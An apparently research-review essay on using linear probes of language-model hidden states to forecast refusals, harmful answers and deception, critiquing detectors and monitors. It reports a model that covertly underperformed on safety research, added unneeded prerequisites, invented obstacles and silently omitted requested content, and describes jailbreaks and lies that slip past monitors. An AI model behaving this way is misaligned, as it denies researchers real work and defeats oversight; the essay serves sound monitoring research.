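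The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across them. Ma and Rui also counted only the final rhyme and didn't test whether the rest of the line changed to prepare for it. The result therefore shows forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but not whether the model also plans backward. The copied state may have held a sound to match rather than a chosen word.

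Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as the one model that passed. All of these models are also modest by current standards. The carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited in Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that at least one newer model also settles on a rhyme at the line break. Still, probing gave similar results for the three large models in this experiment, even though only one of them used the information the probe read.

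### By-products of predicting the next word

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations for why a hidden state would contain information about later words. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token and stores it because it is likely to help later. In the second, breadcrumbs, the model isn't planning. It computes only what it needs for the next token, and some of that happens to be useful later too.

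Ordinary training can encourage both. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states through attention, so an error on a later token also changes how the model learns to compute the earlier states. If ℓ(j) is the error on the prediction at position j, and θ(i) stands for the model's weights as used at position i, the training signal for position i is

∂ℓ(i)/∂θ(i) + Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), summed over all j > i

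The first term rewards the model for predicting the next token well. The sum rewards it for storing information that helps it predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models without the sum, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier hidden states, but it was never rewarded for storing anything in them for later use. The gap in performance between it and an ordinary model therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

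The first experiment tested whether a transformer can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, the model received a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. A small network can easily compute one sine per step, before the result is needed, but it can't compute all ten at the end. The ordinary model learned to compute and store each sine as the numbers arrived. In one version of the task its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

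Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in both ways and measured the average penalty per token, calculated as for a probe. The ordinary model scored 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a version that could see only the current token 5.33. The myopic model was never trained to prepare for later text, yet it kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs account for almost all of that benefit in GPT-2.

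The balance may differ in large models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as models went from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. Current models are far larger than these. But the Pythia runs are a less clean test than the GPT-2 one, because the Pythia models had ordinary pre-training before the myopic training began.

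The same information can be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. Wu and colleagues ask why training put the information there, while Hanna and Ameisen ask what it does, and a breadcrumb can have a large effect on later output. In most of Ma and Rui's models, the state at the word "fright" controls the rhyme, although the model would represent "fright" there even if no rhyme were coming.

The same may be true of harmful requests. When a model reads a question about poison, representing the subject is useful just for predicting the rest of the question. That would explain why *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that harmfulness was readable well before any strong push towards refusal. A probe that relies on such a breadcrumb would give similar scores to two requests that look equally harmful, even if the model was going to refuse one and answer the other.

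### How much can a text classifier predict?

A model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so someone with the text and a copy of the model could work out everything they contain. The practical question is whether a simpler system could make the same prediction from the text without the model. Researchers can test this by training a text classifier on the same examples and labels as the probe, then comparing the two on the same held-out cases.

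Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, did this for fiction. They prompted four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A separate language model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as changing a character's thoughts or feelings, the relations between characters, the outside world, or more than one of these. In a sample of 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

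At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. Jung and colleagues scored them by average precision, which combines precision across all possible thresholds. A constant guess scores roughly the base rate, which averaged between 0.43 and 0.47 over the three labels. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for the next event. They stayed significantly above the constant guess for at least four events ahead in all four models, and for up to nine in Gemma.

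The model may know where its story is going, but the probe could also be picking up clues in the text, because stories are fairly predictable. A reader who has just seen two characters quarrel can guess that their relationship will change again. To test this, Jung and colleagues used a separate model to make two text embeddings of the story so far, one of the whole text and one averaged from the embeddings of its parts, and trained the same kind of classifier on each. For the next event, the probes beat both text classifiers in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09 over the better one. From the second event on, the probes did not significantly beat both in any model.

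So the probes can predict four or more events ahead, but they are demonstrably better than predictions from the text only for the next event. Even that advantage might shrink against a stronger text-based predictor. An embedding compresses a whole story into 3,072 numbers without being tailored to the classifier's task, and a language model trained specifically to predict the next event might do better. An embedding of only the most recent text did beat the two main ones in three of the four models, though it still fell short of the probes. The probes may also have an advantage at longer distances that the tests failed to detect, because each model had only 100 test stories and fewer of them reached those distances.

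They also tested whether the directions the probes had found could be used to change the story. In one model, OLMo, they added the direction for changes in relationships to the hidden states throughout the story. At one of the higher strengths, this raised the share of relationship changes by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. The same method failed in Gemma, where the probes were the most accurate. Both adding and subtracting reduced the share, and many of the stories became incoherent. The OLMo result shows that altering the hidden states along this direction can influence a story, but not that the model uses the direction when it writes without intervention.

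In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. A probe on Qwen3-8B, applied before the model began to reason about the decision, predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier using only word counts, with more weight on rare words, reached 0.631. The uncertainties on the two figures overlap, so the probe may have found little beyond the wording of the conversation. A probe applied after the reasoning reached 0.976, but by then the model had written out most of its reasons for the decision.

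The same conversations gave a very different result with a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had fine-tuned to decide at once. At the end of the prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts. This model's hidden state clearly held a decision that the wording didn't reveal. But the model was about to state that decision in its next token, so the probe gave almost no advance warning.

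Mendi and Bent also had a flaw in their data. The examples where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary chat, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. When they compared examples only within one type of scenario, the probe's accuracy before reasoning fell close to that of the word counts. Safety datasets often have the same weakness, because researchers tend to collect harmful requests from one place and harmless ones from another.

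A probe can outperform a classifier based on the prompt's words and still add little. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) took physics problems that contained an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and measured how much the model's probability for the correct answer fell when they changed that detail. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted which problems would cause a large fall with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for the word-based classifier.

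Mishra and colleagues then tried a baseline that most studies of probes leave out. They fitted a classifier to a single number, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out its guesses are. The classifier reached 0.727. The difference from the probe was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so on 135 problems they could not tell the two apart. Computing the entropy requires running the model, so it isn't a clue in the text, but an operator can get it from the model's output without access to the hidden states. They recommend testing any proposed probe against the most easily obtained signal that could plausibly explain its accuracy.

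### Does a monitor need more than a correlation?

An operator might reply that none of this matters if the alarms are right.

This is correct as long as live traffic resembles the training data. Jung and colleagues tested their probes on stories not used in training, but the same models had written both sets from the same prompt, and whatever clues the probes had learned still worked. A company that runs one model for one narrow purpose and retrains its probe on recent traffic may be in a similar position, and would then have little practical reason to care why its probe works.

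But this argument supports monitoring in general, not the use of hidden states. If the probe relies on clues in the text, a text classifier can use them too, and an operator can run it without access to the model's internals. The probe may still need less compute, because the model computes its hidden states anyway, while a good text classifier can be a separate language model. That is a reason to use a probe even if it detects nothing beyond what the text shows.

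The reply fails when the traffic changes in a way that removes the clue but leaves the behaviour. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests lead to harmful answers, and a probe depends entirely on a clue that appears in 90 of those 100 and in 5% of the harmless requests. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Then users start phrasing their requests differently, and the clue appears in only 20 of the harmful ones. The model still gives harmful answers to all 100, but the detection rate has dropped from 90% to 20%. Because the false alarms are unchanged, the total has fallen only from 585 to 515, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation in traffic.

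Mendi and Bent trained their probes mostly on conversations cut down to three lines. On full conversations, a probe trained on the short ones did little better than chance. The full conversations still contained the information, since the decision was again much easier to read after the reasoning than before it, but the probe's weights no longer matched how the model represented the decision. So a probe can fail when the kind of conversation changes, even if a newly trained probe could still find the signal.

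The physics probe had a related weakness. Confidence fell most when the irrelevant number was very close to the correct answer, such as 6.9 next to 6.928, but the probe mostly recognised the type of problem rather than this near match. Its most confident errors were on problems that looked like the sensitive ones but had no near match. When Mishra and colleagues tried a finished probe on 15 new problems, its AUROC was 0.820 overall but only about 0.67 to 0.69 within each of the two types of problem in the set, so much of the overall score came from telling the two types apart. They also trained probes on some areas of physics and tested them on others, and could not show that the result was better than chance.

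Changing the model can also break the correlation between dangerous subjects and refusals. Fine-tuning may alter which requests a model refuses, even if the requests stay the same. A probe that detects dangerous subjects would then keep predicting refusals that no longer happen.

A probe tied to a real cause should cope better with such changes, but it could still miss some cases that share that cause. Mishra and colleagues found four attention heads whose removal cancelled the drop in confidence for two kinds of irrelevant detail. The directions the probes learned for the two kinds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.018 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). A probe trained on one kind could therefore miss the other, even though the same heads were responsible for both.

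An operator can test whether a probe depends on clues in the text before relying on it. They can leave a whole category of harmful requests out of the probe's training data and then test the probe on that category. They can also write pairs of requests that separate the clue from the behaviour, such as a history question about bombs that the model will answer and a blandly worded request that it will refuse. If the probe's scores follow the word "bomb" and not the refusals, it is acting as a text classifier. After deployment, the operator also needs to check a random sample of the answers the probe didn't flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

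## Can a refusal or a policy violation be predicted before the answer begins?

A warning system can make fewer mistakes if it makes predictions only when its confidence is high. Ashok and May built such a system around their last-token probe for Llama 3.1 8B. They used a held-out validation set to find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions that met it were correct. In use, the system returns the probe's prediction only when the prediction's probability reaches that threshold. Otherwise it defers and lets the model write its answer as usual. If no threshold achieves 90% accuracy, the system always defers.

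Ashok and May ran one test of refusals on WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, and told the model to refuse the malicious ones and comply with the rest. Many of the malicious requests are jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. The other two tests, SelfAware and KnownUnknown, mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, and the model had to reason aloud before it answered or abstained. "Consistency" in the table is the share of the probe's confident predictions that matched what the model then did.

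| What the probe predicted | Data | Share of cases with a confident prediction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or comply | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Abstain or answer | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Abstain or answer | KnownUnknown | 15% | over 90% |
| Break a required JSON format | Three question sets | over 8% on two sets, none on the third | at least 84% |
| Give a low-confidence answer | Three question sets | typically about 4% | high |

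The results in the last two rows are weak. The probe could barely predict when the model would fail to follow JSON, a strict format for structured data, though it did better when the required format was three bullet points. One version of the confidence task used only the quarter of answers to which the model assigned the highest probability and the quarter to which it assigned the lowest. Removing the middle half should have made the task easier, but the probe still deferred in nearly every case.

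The probe's accuracy was close to chance when predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error that the model has no information about. Later results are more encouraging. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used pre-generation states to predict success on maths and coding tasks substantially better than classifiers that used the question's length or words. How well a probe works also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prediction from the question text by 21 to 25 percentage points on two sets of trivia questions, but the margins were much smaller on Qwen3-1.7B.

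Ashok and May added a result about harm when they presented the work at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. An early-warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. That is a large effect, but the figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the system also stopped, and a system that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

### What the guarantee covers

Ashok and May describe their warnings as provably reliable. The proof comes from conformal prediction, a general method for turning a classifier's scores into statements with a known error rate. Suppose the operator accepts an error rate ε of 10% and has n validation examples with known outcomes. For each one, compute how badly the probe did:

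s = 1 − (probability the probe gave to the true label)

Sort these scores from smallest to largest and let q be the score in position k, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For a new request, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. The guarantee is then

P(the true label is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 validation examples, k is 90. If the new request comes from the same source as the validation examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the system keeps the true label. The argument works for any classifier, because a poor one produces a larger q. If exactly one label remains, the system can issue it as a prediction, and otherwise it defers.

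The proof requires the new request and the validation examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but requests that a user keeps rewording until one gets through do not. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes, modelled on an earlier system called SafeSwitch, on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts for three models. The probes caught most of the plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks and flagged some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

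The guarantee also applies to average accuracy over all requests, so accuracy among the alarms can be lower. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests lead to harmful answers, and a probe labels all 20 as harmless and raises 50 false alarms on the others. It is right about 930 requests, or 93%, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee even though it missed every harmful answer and every alarm was wrong.

Ashok and May's original threshold rule avoids part of this problem because it counts only the cases where the probe makes a prediction. But it pools predictions of refusal with predictions of compliance, so one kind could be much less accurate than the other. The conformal proof also doesn't cover this rule. If 20 validation examples clear the threshold and the probe is right on 18, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, and picking the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds that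 passed by luck. The 84% on the JSON task shows that accuracy can fall short of the 90% target in practice. An operator should treat the 90% as a target to check on fresh data.

### Harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers

A monitor could try to predict whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the answer will be harmful. The first depends only on the prompt. The second also depends on the model, since models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. The third differs from the second because a model can fail to refuse and still write something useless or safe.

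The hidden states seem to hold separate information about whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with "abliterated" copies, whose weights were edited to remove the direction in the hidden states that produces refusals. A linear readout separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about equally well in both, with AUROCs that differed by no more than 0.003. The information about harm therefore remained after the edit, though most of the models were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

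Llorente-Saguer also measured an angle of about 73 degrees between a harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. This is weaker evidence that the two are distinct than it seems, because he took one direction from all the prompt's tokens and the other from only the last token. Each direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, when he applied it to the readings used to find the other. Steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which Llorente-Saguer cites, provide more direct evidence because they separated the two signals causally in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

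*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared a detector that reads a model's internal signals with the model's own refusals, counting each refusal as a prediction that the prompt was harmful. On WildJailbreak, the detector scored an F1 of 0.907, while the refusals of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.483. So under attack, too, the model often didn't refuse requests that could be identified as harmful from its internal signals.

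Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lacking the information to answer. Kazei tested small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. He trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse or make up an answer when it lacked the information. The wording of a question already helps predict refusals, since nearly all the questions about recent events name a year, and all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on such questions. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. The probe was better by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the difference of 2.2 points was within the noise, although refusal probes on two other question sets outperformed text-based predictions by 18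 to 25 points on that model.

He then steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on questions it had got wrong. When the steering was strong enough, every answer began like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Writing the opening words by hand, without changing the hidden states, also led to a refusal about a third of the time. At least in this model, the steering direction affects how the answer starts much more than how it ends. Anyone training a probe to predict refusals should therefore label the examples using finished answers.

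One simple alternative to even a good refusal probe is to ask the model whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil had four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predict whether they would refuse a request and then respond to it in a fresh conversation. The predictions were good, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4 to 3.5. Sensitivity is the distance between the refused and answered cases in standard deviations, and on the usual assumption of two equal bell curves, these values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99. Sensitivity dropped substantially for borderline requests, where a forecast would be most useful. Asking requires an extra run of the model but no access to its hidden states.

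*Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes another alternative to a probe, which is to generate a few tokens greedily and compare them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, the system treats the answer as a refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and generates the real answer. Refusals are so formulaic that a few tokens are usually enough to identify one, so a probe that predicts refusals before the first token saves very little time.

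Refusal forecasts have another limitation for an operator looking for policy violations. A refusal is usually the safe outcome, and the dangerous case is a harmful request that the model is going to fulfil. A forecast of no refusal doesn't single out that case, because it also applies to almost all ordinary traffic.

### When a prompt detector looks like a forecast

Researchers often train probes on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, because such labels are easy to get, and then describe the probe's output as a prediction about the answer. For example, *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) trains a probe on samples labelled harmful or benign and describes its output as the probability that the input "will elicit a harmful response". The probe's AUROC was above 0.9, but that doesn't show that the probe can predict which harmful prompts will get a harmful response. The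 paper uses the probe to decide how tightly to restrain a model during fine-tuning, and a detector of harmful prompts may be good enough for that.

The table shows how the two can be confused. The top row comes from *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), in which Luo, Deng and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text to Llama 3.1 8B. The bottom row assumes, for simplicity, that 100 harmless requests produced no harmful answers.

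| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 27 | 73 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 100 |

A detector can get a respectable AUROC for forecasting harmful answers without any information about what the model will do with a harmful request. For example, a detector that gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0 catches all 27 harmful answers, and its AUROC is (100 + 73/2) / 173, or 0.79, counting ties as half. The AUROC is above 0.5 only because of the harmless requests in the bottom row. Adding more of them to the test set would raise it further without making the detector any better at separating the 27 from the 73.

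Luo and colleagues tested whether a real detector can separate them. Their detector uses attention rather than hidden states, measuring how strongly the end of the prompt attends to a few artificial vectors inserted near the beginning. A classifier trained on prompt labels turns those measurements into a harmfulness score. They wrote each request in a plain and a wrapped version, let Llama answer both, and used a separate safety model to label the answers. The wrapping raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

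Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting which would succeed was 0.220, with a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.343. In 78% of pairs of one failed and one successful attack, the score rated the failed attack as more dangerous. This reversal also appeared with other measurement methods, in three target models and under two judges. It probably occurs because Llama's refusals depend on similar evidence of harm, so wording that hides the harm both lowers the score and makes a refusal less likely. The reversal is compatible with the finding that signs of harm survive jailbreaks, because those signs can be strong enough to distinguish an attack from a harmless request and still be weakest in the attacks that succeed.

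With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as blocking at random would have, but most of its correct detections of harmful requests prevented no harm.

Much of this problem went away when Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features, labelling each prompt by whether the answer turned out harmful. Among the wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC was 0.930 on requests it had not seen in training and 0.875 on an unseen type of wrapper. These figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successful attacks. On WildJailbreak, the same approach reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same Llama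 model in which probes trained on successful attacks did worse than chance on other kinds of attack. So the model's internal states as it reads the prompt contain information about which attacks will work, but a probe trained on one kind of attack may not recognise other kinds.

Ashok and May's WildJailbreak result needs the same scrutiny. They labelled each case by whether the model refused, which is better than labelling it by whether the prompt was malicious. But they had told the model to refuse malicious requests, so the two labels matched whenever it followed that instruction. A probe that recognised only malice could therefore have got many of its confident predictions right. Ruling this out would require scoring the probe on the malicious requests alone, where it could not use malice to predict which ones the model would refuse.

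### ForeSight: reading the first token

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, label finished answers and predict after the answer's first token. In their tests, the same classifier was less accurate when they applied it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

ForeSight uses hidden states from many layers. For each layer, Wang and colleagues fit a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then keep the hidden-state values with the largest weights. They group values that rise and fall together across the training examples and replace each group with its average. Layers whose classifiers did better in validation count for more, and a small neural network turns the combined result into a probability of harm. For Llama on one benchmark, this left 648 values per answer and gave an F1 score about five points higher than using the full hidden states.

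The tests of ForeSight used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with prompts from five safety benchmarks. The first two columns of figures give the F1 score when the training and test data come from the same benchmark. The last two give the average F1 score on the other four benchmarks when ForeSight is trained only on the one named in the row.

| Benchmark used for training | Llama, same benchmark | Qwen, same benchmark | Llama, other four | Qwen, other four |
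|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 83.1 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 72.0 | 58.6 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 74.5 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 81.5 | 52.7 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 59.6 |
| Average | 73.1 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 63.3 |

On a new benchmark, ForeSight's F1 falls by about 21 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. The remaining scores are less impressive than they look, because the reported figures are consistent with an F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. On that measure, a classifier that called every answer harmless would score about 38 on HarmEval with Llama and almost 50 with Qwen. ForeSight transferred better than the three other trained detectors in the comparison. But all five benchmarks consist of prompts chosen for their risk, and ordinary traffic would differ from any of them more than they differ from each other.

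ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of the ten same-benchmark comparisons, against rivals that included large language models and dedicated safety classifiers reading the first ten tokens of the answer. Those text-based rivals may have been at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues say the rivals also saw the prompt, but the printed instructions for the language models describe the input as only the opening of the reply, and tell them to choose "harmless" if it is ambiguous. RoBERTa, the one text classifier trained on the same labels, got the same scores on HarmEval as it would by calling every answer harmless. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a properly trained text classifier would do if it read the prompt and the first few words of the answer.

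Some evidence suggests that the signal affects the answer. When Wang and colleagues moved the hidden state at the first token away from the direction their classifiers associate with harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 79% to 70%, while a random change of the same kind lowered it to 74%. They also took 25 cases where Llama had given a harmful answer and resampled the first token to find one that ForeSight scored as low-risk. They found one in 21 cases, and 17 of the final answers were safe. Some of those might have been safe with any new first token.

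The biggest problem is how Wang and colleagues chose the test cases. They had three language models judge every finished answer and kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removed 24% of Llama's answers and 13% of Qwen's. It also removed a much larger share of the harmful answers than of the harmless ones. By majority vote, Qwen gave 456 harmful answers across the five benchmarks, and only 227 of them were kept.

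Only 9 of the 467 Qwen answers retained for HarmEval were harmful, so a test set drawn from them could contain only one or two. ForeSight's published accuracy of 98.94% and F1 of 83.06 are exactly what it would score on 94 answers, one of them harmful, if it caught the harmful answer and raised one false alarm. If it had missed that answer and raised no false alarms, its accuracy would have been the same, but its F1 would have been about 50. The highest F1 in the table may therefore depend on a single answer.

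Wang and colleagues went back to the disputed answers and found that ForeSight's scores tended to rise with the number of judges who called an answer harmful. The average rank correlation was only 0.34, though, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ForeSight also made familiar kinds of mistakes. Some false alarms came from sensitive prompts that the model had answered safely, and some misses were jailbreaks framed as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. A live monitor would have to score all of these cases, including the disputed answers.

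## Can a deceptive answer be predicted before it is given?

Deception is harder to label than refusal, which a reader can usually recognize from the finished answer. The same false sentence can be an error, a line in a role-play or a lie. Suppose an assistant tells a user that last night's backup succeeded when it had failed. If the backup software had reported success, the assistant made an honest error. If the user had asked the assistant to play a careless technician, it was following instructions. If the software had returned an error message and the assistant reported success anyway, it probably lied. To train a probe on lies, researchers need evidence of what the model had grounds to believe as well as a record of what it wrote.

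### What counts as a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be reacting to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a role. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts what it said elsewhere may still be sincere.

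Researchers can avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the model asserted something it believed to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this a knowing falsehood and accepts several kinds of evidence for the belief. The context may state the truth plainly, as the error message does in the backup example. The model may reliably give the true answer once researchers remove whatever was pushing it to lie. Or it may have done well on training data that it could fit only by treating the true answer as correct.

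Evidence of deception is by far the easiest to collect when it is in the context, because anyone can check the transcript. A text monitor can check it too, so a probe would add most where the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Reliable labels are hardest to get in those cases.

### A model that quietly did worse work

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was hindering their safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the report OpenAI published in November. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

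OpenAI measured the effect by giving Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI then removed runs in stages to see what explained the gap.

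| Runs removed | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The behaviour is very hard to label in a single run. Astra left most items undone even in the capabilities version, so a poor result on a safety task may be an ordinary failure. The difference between the two versions appears only in the average over many matched tasks, and that average can't serve as a training label for a probe.

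It is also unclear how much of this was deception. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. But in one case IT之家 describes, Astra misled a researcher, whatever its motive. The researcher asked for an export that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

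The last row of the table suggests that a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning could serve as an early warning, but such doubts are common. In employees' everyday use, they appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety-related tasks, while an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so appeared in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. An alarm for every doubt would go off about thirty times for each explicit decision. A probe would be valuable if it could identify the doubts that lead to withheld work.

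### Probes that score text already written

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses the same method and describes it in detail. The training data are 306 pairs built from true facts. Each fact appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The probe learns to tell the two copies apart from the hidden states at the fact's tokens, excluding the last five. The wording before those five tokens is the same in both copies, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the hidden states. The hope is that these changes include an intention to finish the sentence truthfully or falsely.

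Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in staged scenarios, such as one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a test. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would raise an alarm, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error fixed, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

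The probe scores every token of the response and averages the scores, so it gives a result only after the response is complete. An operator could read the scores as they come in, but the published detection rates don't show how early in the response they would reveal a lie.

It is also not entirely clear what probes of this kind detect. Models sometimes fail to deceive when researchers instruct them to. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compared the successful and failed attempts and found an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The probe apparently detected that the prompt called for deception, regardless of what the model then wrote. Such a probe could score almost perfectly in laboratory tests but be of little use for catching a model that lies without being instructed to.

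### Other lies, other models

Several benchmarks now test whether deception probes work on lies unlike those they were trained on. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when applied to a different type of lie, particularly when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone.

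Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, suspected that some of the test models in earlier work weren't lying. A model fine-tuned to deny something may come to believe the denial or just repeat it as a reflex. So they trained 13 new models with hidden behaviours and checked whether the models believed what they denied. One model believes that its user is female. It uses the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's reasoning showed the belief.

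The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
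| Classifier on yes/no replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the test contained only lies that showed up in the reasoning. The first probe failed partly because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, no longer separated lies from honest answers. The probe still tended to score lies higher, and its AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75.

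Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on models from the same collection. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources and used larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. To test a denial, they appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was "Yes." with its score when the reply was "No." They tried this on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, about 0.82 on the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. The probe added little on these models, because comparing the probabilities the model itself gave to "Yes" and "No" after the same question worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

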